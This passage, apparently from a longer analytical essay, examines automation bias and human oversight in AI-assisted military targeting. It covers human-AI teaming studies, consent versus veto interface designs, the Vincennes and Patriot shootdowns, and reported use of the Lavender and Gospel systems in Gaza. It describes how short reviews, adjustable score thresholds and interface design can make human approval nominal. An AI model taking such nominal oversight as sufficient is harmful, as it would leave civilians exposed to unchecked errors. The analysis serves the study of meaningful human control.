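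People's accounts of their own independence are also weak evidence, because someone who followed a machine blindly might well give their own reasons for agreeing with it. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in the military, gave some participants advice from a robot and others advice from a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody who had the robot adviser described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

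### Are two better than the better one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments to compare people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

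In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) that covers 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone. Still, the pattern has now appeared in two nearly separate bodies of research, one mostly on older kinds of AI and the other on generative models.

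An officer working with a program can make fewer mistakes than she would alone but more than the program would alone. Suppose the program classifies 90 of 100 buildings correctly, the officer alone would get 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right about 72 buildings and both wrong about two. They will disagree about the other 26, and the program will be right about 18 of these. If the officer settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she will get 85 buildings right on average, more than her 80 but fewer than the program's 90. To do better than the program, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly. She can do this only if she has some idea of when the program is likely to be wrong, which is what advocates of calibrated trust want to teach her.

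This research is a limited guide to targeting because the studies differ enormously and cover many kinds of work. Comparing the combination of person and program with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because an army has to choose between them before it knows which will do better. When the two are about equally good, the higher score partly reflects luck, which makes the combination look a little worse than it is.

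More importantly, average accuracy gives a wrong strike and a missed target the same weight. Imagine that the army strikes only if the officer and the program both call a building a headquarters. With the same error rates, the program alone would wrongly mark 10 of every 100 ordinary buildings. The officer would catch eight of these, leaving two wrong strikes. But the army would miss 28 of every 100 real headquarters, up from 10 with the program alone. The officer's veto can therefore lower overall accuracy, but it may well be worthwhile if a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a correct one is good.

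The calculation assumes that the officer judges independently. If she defers to the machine in 60% of disagreements, roughly as people did in the drone experiments, she will let through about five of the eight mistakes she would otherwise have caught. About seven of the ten wrong strikes will then go ahead, and the veto will lose most of its benefit.

One way to preserve it might be to give the officer a different job from the program's, such as checking separate video for civilians. Vaccaro and colleagues found in the 2026 analysis that combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, although they caution that the difference may reflect other features of those experiments.

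### What a field experiment would need

The aircraft and drone experiments used still pictures, and none of the decisions could kill anyone. People may be more careful when lives are at stake, or they may be tired and frightened and want somebody else to decide. The participants were mostly civilians, cadets or trainees. Even the Israeli personnel were taking part in a study, and people who know researchers are watching may look harder for mistakes.

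Another weakness of the West Point comparison is that its civilians answered in 2022 and its cadets in 2025, and public use of AI chatbots took off in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from the later date. A new civilian sample would be an easy way to find out how much the date matters. Kahn and colleagues also suggest similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers.

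Another gap is what people do when the system gives no advice. In the aircraft rounds without advice, people could not revise their answers, so Kahn and colleagues could measure only whether people followed bad advice. In targeting, missing advice could be at least as dangerous as bad advice. If a program normally warns about nearby schools but misses one, the officer may take the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no school.

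The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, an error rate no army would accept in a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers with a reliable program may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes than these experiments suggest.

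A field experiment with serving targeting staff, their normal software and a normal queue of nominations could fill most of these gaps. It would have to take place in exercises or use old cases in which investigators later established the truth, because nobody could deliberately add mistakes to real strikes. The organisers would plant some wrong nominations and leave out some warnings the program should have given. They would randomly vary how much time officers had and whether they could see evidence from outside the program. They would also give the same cases to officers without the program and to the program alone, to see whether the two together do better than either one.

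If the program rarely makes mistakes, researchers would need many nominations to measure the share that officers catch. To estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points, they need officers to face about 96 errors, which takes about 9,600 nominations if the program is wrong once in 100. Planting more errors would shorten the experiment, but officers who keep finding mistakes will start looking for them, and researchers would then overestimate the share officers catch in normal work.

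The organisers should also record what happens after an officer refuses a nomination, which none of these experiments did. Suppose officers spot 80% of the planted mistakes, but half of their refusals arrive too late or go unread. Their refusals would then stop only 40% of the wrong strikes. Training the officers until they spotted every mistake would raise that to 50%, while ensuring that every refusal took effect would raise it to 80%.

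## How interfaces move the decision

An officer can stop a wrong strike by refusing to approve it, but the design of her screen affects how often she refuses. Suppose she can approve a nominated target in 20 seconds, but refusing one takes three minutes because she has to fill in a form and telephone the planning staff. One refusal then takes as long as nine approvals. She can still refuse any target, but she will probably do so less often in a busy hour.

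People disagree about whether the right to refuse is enough. Official assurances about human decision-makers seem to imply that the officer makes the decision as long as the refuse button works. On this view, she is a trained professional, and an awkward form does not excuse bombing a clinic. Critics reply that some choices are only formal. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't blame me* that oversight based on such "pseudo-choices" is neither effective nor morally responsible.

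An army could test this by showing the same nominations to two similar groups of officers on different screens. If one group approved more of the wrong strikes, the designer of its screen would have determined part of the outcome and so shared control with the officers.

### Ten levels and four functions

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. The version that people usually quote has ten levels:

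1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
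10. It acts entirely by itself and ignores the person.

A single number for the level of automation can be misleading, because a system may automate only part of a task. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided tasks into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation.

The program that nominated the two-storey building might automate everything except acting. It picks three video clips from 40 cameras without showing the officer what it left out. It combines the clips with phone intercepts to produce a score of 97%, then proposes one building, one bomb and one time, and the officer presses approve. A minister could truthfully tell parliament that no bomb falls without a human command, even though software does nearly all the work leading up to it.

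In the reverse case, analysts watch the video, a commander chooses the building after talking to a lawyer, and a missile steers itself to the coordinates. A machine performs the final act, but people have much more control over which building it destroys.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) advises against high levels of automation where conditions keep changing, because no algorithm can allow for everything. Designers may consider the extra work for operators inefficient, but Cummings thinks it keeps operators engaged and aware of the situation.

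### What a designer can change

Faas and colleagues varied how many actions a supervisor could choose from. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI greyed some out, so that different groups could select six, four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

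People with one option chose faster and more accurately, which is unsurprising because that option was the right one. People with two options were no more accurate than people with six. After the crash, people with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible.

Participants could also reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because rejecting everything could not save the drone. An officer's refusal spares the building, so the figure is a poor guide to how often officers would refuse. The result about responsibility is more worrying. If two options are enough to make people feel they have chosen, a designer could add a needlessly large bomb beside the sensible one, and the officer would feel responsible for choosing between them but might never consider whether to bomb at all.

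When an officer can't check every nomination, the order of the list affects how many mistakes she can find. Suppose she has 60 nominations and time to check 12 carefully, and the program is correct on 99% of those at the top of its ranking and 80% of those at the bottom. Checking the top 12 would cover 0.12 mistakes on average, while checking the bottom 12 would cover 2.4. A commander who wants to hit the surest targets first will probably put the highest scores at the top, where the officer has the fewest mistakes to find. Order can matter within a nomination too. Cummings compares automation bias to the primacy effect, people's tendency to remember best the striking cues they see first. An officer who reads "headquarters, 97%" before she watches the video may judge it differently than if she had watched it first.

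The designer also decides how to display confidence. The screen could show how often the program has been right in similar towns when it gave this score, and the age of its newest evidence. It could colour every building above 95% red, so that 95.1% and 99.9% look the same. Or it could show only the label "headquarters", which gives the officer no sign of any doubt.

Access to the underlying evidence helps only if people look at it. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a separate tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave them wrong directions. The participants could have checked the aid against other information that contradicted it, but 39 of the 40 made errors by following it. An officer who has to leave her main screen and open three menus to find the video may do no better.

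A time limit can also make evidence useless. If she needs 40 seconds to open the video and watch the street, a 10-second limit has the same effect as hiding the video. The designer must then decide what happens when the time runs out.

### Consent or veto

A program might mistake a clinic for a headquarters and nominate it as a target to an officer who is on the phone about something else. The clinic survives if the system needs her consent to strike, but not if it strikes unless she vetoes the target within 60 seconds. Her information, attention and opinion of the program are the same in both cases.

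To compare the two designs over a longer period, suppose she receives 100 nominations, of which ten are wrong. She is distracted during 30 of them, 27 correct and three wrong. When she is attentive, she approves every correct nomination and refuses eight in ten of the wrong ones. As before, V is the value of a correct strike and C is the harm from a wrong one.

| | Needs her consent | Goes ahead unless she vetoes it |
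|---|---|---|
| Correct strikes | 63 | 90 |
| Wrong strikes, on average | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Total value if C = 20V | 35V | 2V |
| Total value if C = 5V | 56V | 68V |

A veto system treats silence as approval, so the 30 nominations she misses all become strikes. At the program's 90% accuracy, 27 of those strikes are correct and three are wrong, so the veto system is better only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a correct one is good. If C is 20V, the approval threshold is 95%, which the program doesn't meet.

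Air-defence crews have a better reason to accept a veto system than people deciding whether to strike buildings, because few buildings pose as urgent a threat as an incoming missile. If a crew holds fire and a missile hits its ship, the loss may be as bad as shooting down the wrong aircraft. If both losses count as 20V, the threshold falls to 20/41, or about 49%.

This comparison overstates the benefit of requiring consent because it assumes that a distracted officer does nothing. If she presses approve to clear her screen, the recommendation goes ahead, as it would under a veto system. If she does that for all 30, the two columns of the table become identical.

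Another drawback of a veto is that it gives people little to do until something goes wrong. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the three elements of meaningful human control, told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 percent of the time "and then leap in". In the same article, Igor Cherepinsky, who worked on autonomy at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted that designers hand control back to a human when they don't know what else to do, even if the human has no chance of success.

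### The moral buffer

Cummings argues that an interface can also make people feel less responsible for what they do. She calls this a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets operators feel detached from the consequences of their actions. She had already applied the idea to weapons in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004).

Cummings begins with physical distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. According to Cummings, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when the person was somewhere else. She also cites Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who found many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand combat but virtually none among people firing from far away. Grossman thinks video screens and thermal sights add emotional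 distance to physical distance.

People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they do it in a group. Cummings suggests that operators may treat a computer that advises them as another member of the group and shift some of their responsibility onto it, especially if they see it as a legitimate authority.

The argument is plausible, but most of this evidence is indirect. Milgram varied how close people were to their victim, and bomber crews were far from their targets long before they had computers. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is more relevant, since people with a single option felt less responsible. But it measured how they felt after a simulated crash, and someone who feels less responsible may still decide carefully. Distance can also improve decisions, because an officer in a quiet room has no reason to fear for her life. Designers can keep that advantage and still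 reduce the buffer, for instance by showing live video of the people at the door instead of a pin on a map.

Elish (2019) describes a related problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which operators take the blame for accidents although they had only limited control over the system. The same screen could make the officer feel too little responsibility before the strike and then leave them with too much of the blame.

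### Patriot and the habit of agreeing

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army used its Patriot missile system with how the US Navy used Aegis, a similar system for ships. Both systems can leave the decision to fire to a person or fire by themselves unless someone stops them. Operators of both can identify aircraft themselves or let the software do it.

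The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default and, for ballistic missiles, stressed how little time operators have to decide. Critics said that Patriot training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

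Requiring consent stops a system from attacking when its operator does nothing, but the operator may still agree out of habit. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. They quote a researcher who called such a system, in the hands of badly trained staff, "de facto a fully automated system".

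In a 2021 study of air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts similarly argued that operators need to understand how a system selects targets, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's output. Bode has warned about humans who are in the loop only for reassurance. The Patriot operator who confirmed a wrong target fits that description, even though the system could not fire without him.

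The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft on Aegis, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might not be working properly. However, relying on people does not necessarily make a crew more restrained. The same manual told sailors to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response. That rule could have led them to treat an airliner with a faulty transponder as an enemy.

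### What the Vincennes displayed

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as the opposite failure. They write that the crew overruled a correct identification by Aegis. Kahn and colleagues write the same in the West Point study.

The Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, which was still a matter for human judgement.

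The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, while the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor labelled the new radar track "unknown-assumed enemy". Another sailor selected the track to read its identification signal. As the airliner flew on, his device kept receiving signals from around the airfield, because operators had to move its range setting by hand. The inquiry concluded that he could have picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14 fighter, and someone typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen that the captain and his advisers shared. The system let operators add such labels, so the sailor's mistake appeared among the ship's radar data.

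One crew member jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge it.

Aegis measured the altitude correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missile hit it. But the large screen could not display altitude in real time. Shortly before the captain fired, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout on his own console. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues. The captain was busy with the gunboats and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

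The crew believed each other's reports instead of the altitude reading, which the large screen did not show. Aegis never made a correct identification for them to reject, so the Vincennes is a much weaker example of algorithm aversion than its reputation suggests. More trust in Aegis as a whole might even have strengthened the crew's belief in the "F-14" label. They needed more trust in the altitude reading specifically, and a screen that showed it prominently.

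The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed because he thought the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him and ignoring his warnings. The Department of Defense was investigating its own people and equipment, so its praise for Aegis calls for some caution, although witnesses on another ship, the USS Sides, confirmed that the aircraft was climbing.

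Cummings blames the display more than the crew because it did not show how fast the altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings from different times and calculate the change during a battle. Crist thought that a quick look at the console would have been enough. Both are partly right, since a single reading of 12,000 feet should have cast doubt on the claim that a fighter was diving, but it took at least two readings to show that the aircraft was climbing.

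### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedies save time. The inquiry recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way for the identification device to follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending", which a captain can read in less than a second. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (1988), Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays.

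To make changes like this, engineers have to know how crews really work. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, to a gap between software developers and users. In an earlier Patriot case, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists had written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer so long without restarting it.

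*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once an army fields a system, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Early certification makes sense because it is hard to add evidence to a screen that was not designed to show it. But ARI probably overstates how much is fixed. The Army and the Navy ran similar systems in very different ways, and a commander can change a default mode or add a second operator without rewriting the software.

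Other remedies take up the officer's time. One is to ask for her judgement before she sees the program's. If she needs three minutes to form a view, 100 nominations take five hours. People answered first in both the West Point and the drone experiments, but the drone operators still usually gave way when the robot disagreed, so answering first doesn't reliably prevent deference. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether answering first helps at all. A more certain benefit is a record of what the officer thought before the program influenced her, which commanders can use to see how often the program changes her mind.

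The evidence for requiring reasons is better. Cummings describes a 2000 study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made people justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation. These people followed wrong advice less often, overlooked fewer problems that the automation had missed, and performed better overall. Writing a sentence per nomination might take a minute, or 100 minutes for 100 nominations. The officer should have to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals, since otherwise approving is easier. Even so, she may paste the same sentence every time. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses the related idea of "reflection machines", software that questions a user's reasoning instead of simply giving an answer.

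Independent evidence is probably the most valuable remedy and the slowest. The inquiry called visual identification the only positive way to tell an airliner from a hostile aircraft, but the Vincennes had no aircraft available to do this. The USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking Flight 655 with its own equipment. Its captain judged the airliner no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. For the two-storey building, a separate drone might take half an hour to arrive, and the officer might need several minutes to watch its video. Skitka's gauges and the adviser's unread console suggest that the evidence should appear on the main screen, perhaps with the approve button disabled until the officer has opened it.

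Escalation is useful only if the senior person can add something. The captain of the Vincennes told the commander of the regional task force that he intended to fire. The commander told him to warn the aircraft first and then agreed. He had no usable data link, so he could not check the ship's reports, and his approval added a second person's authority but no new information. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible, because people tend to feel less responsible in a group. That is a reason to send a case to one named commander who has separate evidence, and to pause any countdown until the commander answers.

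Software could help choose which cases to send. Van Diggelen suggests that a machine might recognise morally sensitive situations and leave those decisions to a person. It would miss a clinic it had misclassified as a headquarters, so the fixed rule about residential streets is still a useful backup. If one nomination in ten goes to a commander who spends 15 minutes on each, 100 nominations take two and a half hours of his day.

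The officer cannot apply all of these remedies to every case. If she needs three minutes to form her own view, one to write a reason and six to watch separate video, each nomination takes ten minutes and 100 take almost 17 hours. In a ten-hour shift, she could give 50 nominations the full ten minutes and the other 50 two minutes each. To do more, she would need a colleague, a shorter list or a later deadline, all of which depend on her commander.

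## Review time and approval thresholds in Gaza

The war in Gaza is the best-known case of an army using software to draw up long lists of targets. After Hamas-led gunmen killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages, Israel began one of the deadliest air campaigns of this century. Critics say officers checked each person for a few seconds before approving them for bombing, so their approval was a formality. The Israeli military says an analyst examined every target independently and a commander decided on every strike.

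People also disagree about who made the decisions, if the checks really were that short. Some blame the software because officers reportedly treated its output almost as an order. Others blame the commanders who set the minimum score and how many civilians could die in each strike.

### From a rating to a strike

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for military sites. An analyst vets each recommendation. If it passes, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank".

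The system greatly increased the supply of targets. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, quotes a former chief of staff as saying that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day, compared with at most about 120 a day in 2014.

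Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Lavender program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad (*‘Lavender’*, 2024). Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on a few confirmed militants and unlabelled data on everyone else, and it scores each person by their statistical resemblance to the confirmed cases.

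A score of 90 means that someone strongly resembles a militant, not that there is a 90% chance they are one. Changing phones or addresses often could reportedly raise a person's score, and in a war many civilians do both.

According to +972's sources, a junior suspect's rating led to a strike in five steps:

1. The army set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.
2. An officer checked that the person was male, for example by listening to his voice.
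3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when he entered his family's home.
4. Officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with the number their orders allowed.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. Their statement, last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that a person's inclusion can never be the only basis for an attack (IDF, 2024). According to the statement, an analyst must assess the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the finding, and a commander then decides whether to strike.

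In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained the footage, he described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He was talking about the 2021 war, and he too insisted that people made the final decisions.

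### What is documented, reported and denied

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) provides some of the best evidence. Kingsley and other New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The army attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days | Documented | The army's own figure |
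| Officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike | Documented | An order whose content the Times confirmed with officers; the army accepts that its rules changed |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Reported, denied | Four of +972's sources; the army denies that such a kill list exists |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | Reported, denied | One officer's account of his own work; the army says analysts must examine each target independently |
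| About 10% of the names were wrong | Reported | +972's sources, describing an internal check of several hundred names |
| Some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough | Reported, denied as policy | Three officers who spoke to the Times |

In a footnote citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues express doubts about the seconds-long reviews. The Post reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. But it also reported that at the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. At times, they had to confirm only that the target was male.

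Kahn and colleagues are probably right that not all reviews took only a few seconds, but their source supports +972's account of some units. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

The officer who spoke of 20 seconds was describing only the check on the name. He said a strike still depended on a separate review of the expected civilian harm.

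Accounts in +972 Magazine differ on how long this practice lasted. The article says the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, after the accuracy check. One source says the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while another says the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later. So the number of people whom officers approved after a 20-second check could be much smaller than 37,000, which is the highest reported number of people marked, not a count of strikes.

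### The arithmetic of review

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" around the clock. Suppose each worked eight hours a day and the group only reviewed names, 37,000 in total.

| Time per name | Person-hours | Time for 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 hours |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 | 5 working days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 working days |

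The soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's recommendations, so the real times would have been longer. Still, a 20-minute review of every name looks feasible if commanders had been willing to wait a few more days or weeks. If the list was really that long, a five-hour review of every name was impossible in the first weeks of the war, so the longest reviews the Post describes must have been for a small share of targets.

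The officer in +972's report said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty checks would take 20 minutes, so they can't have filled his shift. He said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval.

How many wrong names get through depends on three numbers:

missed errors = recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

If 10% of 37,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers have 3,700 wrong names to find. They would let through 1,850 if they missed half of them and 740 if they missed a fifth.

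Extra time helps reviewers catch more errors only if they use it to check something that could reveal the mistake. The officer said that the most common error occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice would never catch this error, however long the officer listened, though it might catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife. If one wrong name in ten belonged to a woman, a perfect voice check would still miss 90% of the errors, or 3,330 people. Under the tracking test for meaningful human control, the check responded to the target's sex but not to whether he was a fighter.

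The same officer defended relying on Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that in a war it isn't worth spending an analyst's time on a junior militant. The first argument has some force as a reason to trust the score, since angry and grieving people make mistakes too. But it doesn't give the officer control over a decision to which he says he added nothing.

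### How good is the 10% figure?

The reported error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so a list of 37,000 names would contain about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong ones.

The definition of a correct result matters more. According to +972 Magazine, the checkers assessed whether Lavender had correctly identified someone's "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they could have marked a rescue worker as a correct result.

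The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, Lavender had correctly marked 33,300 militants. Yet Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Members of Islamic Jihad might account for the difference, but only if Lavender missed almost no militants. It seems more likely that the error rate was above 10% when the list was longest, or that the army was using a broader definition of a militant by then.

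Other errors arise after someone has identified the right man. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used to inform its actions in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Kingsley describes a strike aimed at a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

### Lowering the threshold

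The officer who described the 20-second check said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

The figures below are invented, but they show how this works.

| Minimum score | People listed | Wrong names | Share wrong |
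|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 600 | 4% |
| 80 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 10% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 8,500 | 23% |

Suppose the army checks a sample of names that score at least 80 and tells its officers that the program is right nine times in ten. A week later, a commander lowers the minimum score to 70. The software and the officers' trust in it have not changed, but the list is now 48% longer and contains more than three times as many wrong names. If reviewers still miss half the errors, the number of wrong names they approve rises from 1,250 to 4,250.

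The officers' trust was well calibrated at the old threshold and is too high at the new one, although they have done nothing differently. The new average of 23% understates the error rate among the 12,000 people the commander has added, 6,000 of whom are not militants. By the break-even formula for a strike, targeting them makes sense only if the harm of a wrong strike is no greater than the benefit of a correct one, and the formula doesn't count harm to anyone else in the house.

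Commanders can also raise the threshold. Moving the minimum score from 70 to 90 in this example would remove 7,900 wrong names without anyone reviewing a file, but would also leave out 14,100 real militants. Or they can change how much evidence an approval needs. When the army cut the required number of human sources from two to one, it made approvals easier at every score.

### The limit on civilian deaths

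Another threshold is the limit on how many civilians officers may endanger, and the evidence for it is much better. Before the war, according to Kingsley, many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. An order the next day limited the total number of civilians endangered to 500 a day, but the leadership removed that limit two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

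The officer in +972 Magazine recalled different numbers. He said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Commanders then raised it again. The two accounts differ on dates and figures, but in both, commanders changed how many strikes were possible by changing the limit.

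The military replies that its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike. A limit of 20 civilians doesn't disprove this, since an officer could still refuse a strike that endangered ten. But one of +972's sources, who served in a target operations room, said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

A limit also depends on the estimate that officers compare with it. The Times reported that officers often assumed a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they judged largely from mobile phone use. On 16 November 2023, a strike hit a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, this method would have put four people in the house. Relatives had moved in, and 52 people were there. Survivors counted at least 42 dead. The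 army said it was aiming at a tunnel. On that estimate of four, any higher limit would have allowed the strike, and a careful officer who saw only the estimate would not have stopped it.

The limit on civilian deaths per strike probably affected the total more than the quality of review did. If 1,000 strikes on homes each killed the named person and five civilians, and 10% of the names were wrong, they would kill 900 militants and 5,100 civilians. Perfect reviewers would cancel the 100 wrong strikes and save 600 civilians. A rule that cut the average number of bystanders killed per strike from five to two would save 3,000, even if reviewers caught none of the wrong names.

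### Who decided?

Lavender's scores seem to have determined which junior suspects many officers considered. Commanders decided how many names there were, how much confirmation each needed and how many bystander deaths were allowed. Kahn and colleagues attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, so on this point they agree with +972's sources more than their footnote suggests.

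Pressure for more targets also came from people. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that it did not have 5,000 approved targets.

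Ben Daniel seems right to argue that when software produces targets by the thousand, we learn very little about who is dying or why from knowing that a person signed off on each strike. His claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI is harder to establish. In the first five days, about half the army's targets were what it called "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. The army had already bombed such buildings in 2014, seven years before it first used the Gospel in an operation.

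Senior commanders did not make every important choice. One of +972's sources said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels". The Post reported that senior commanders who read intelligence reports on potential targets did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. Without that information, a commander with the authority to approve a strike cannot know how much to trust the evidence.

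### Records that would settle it

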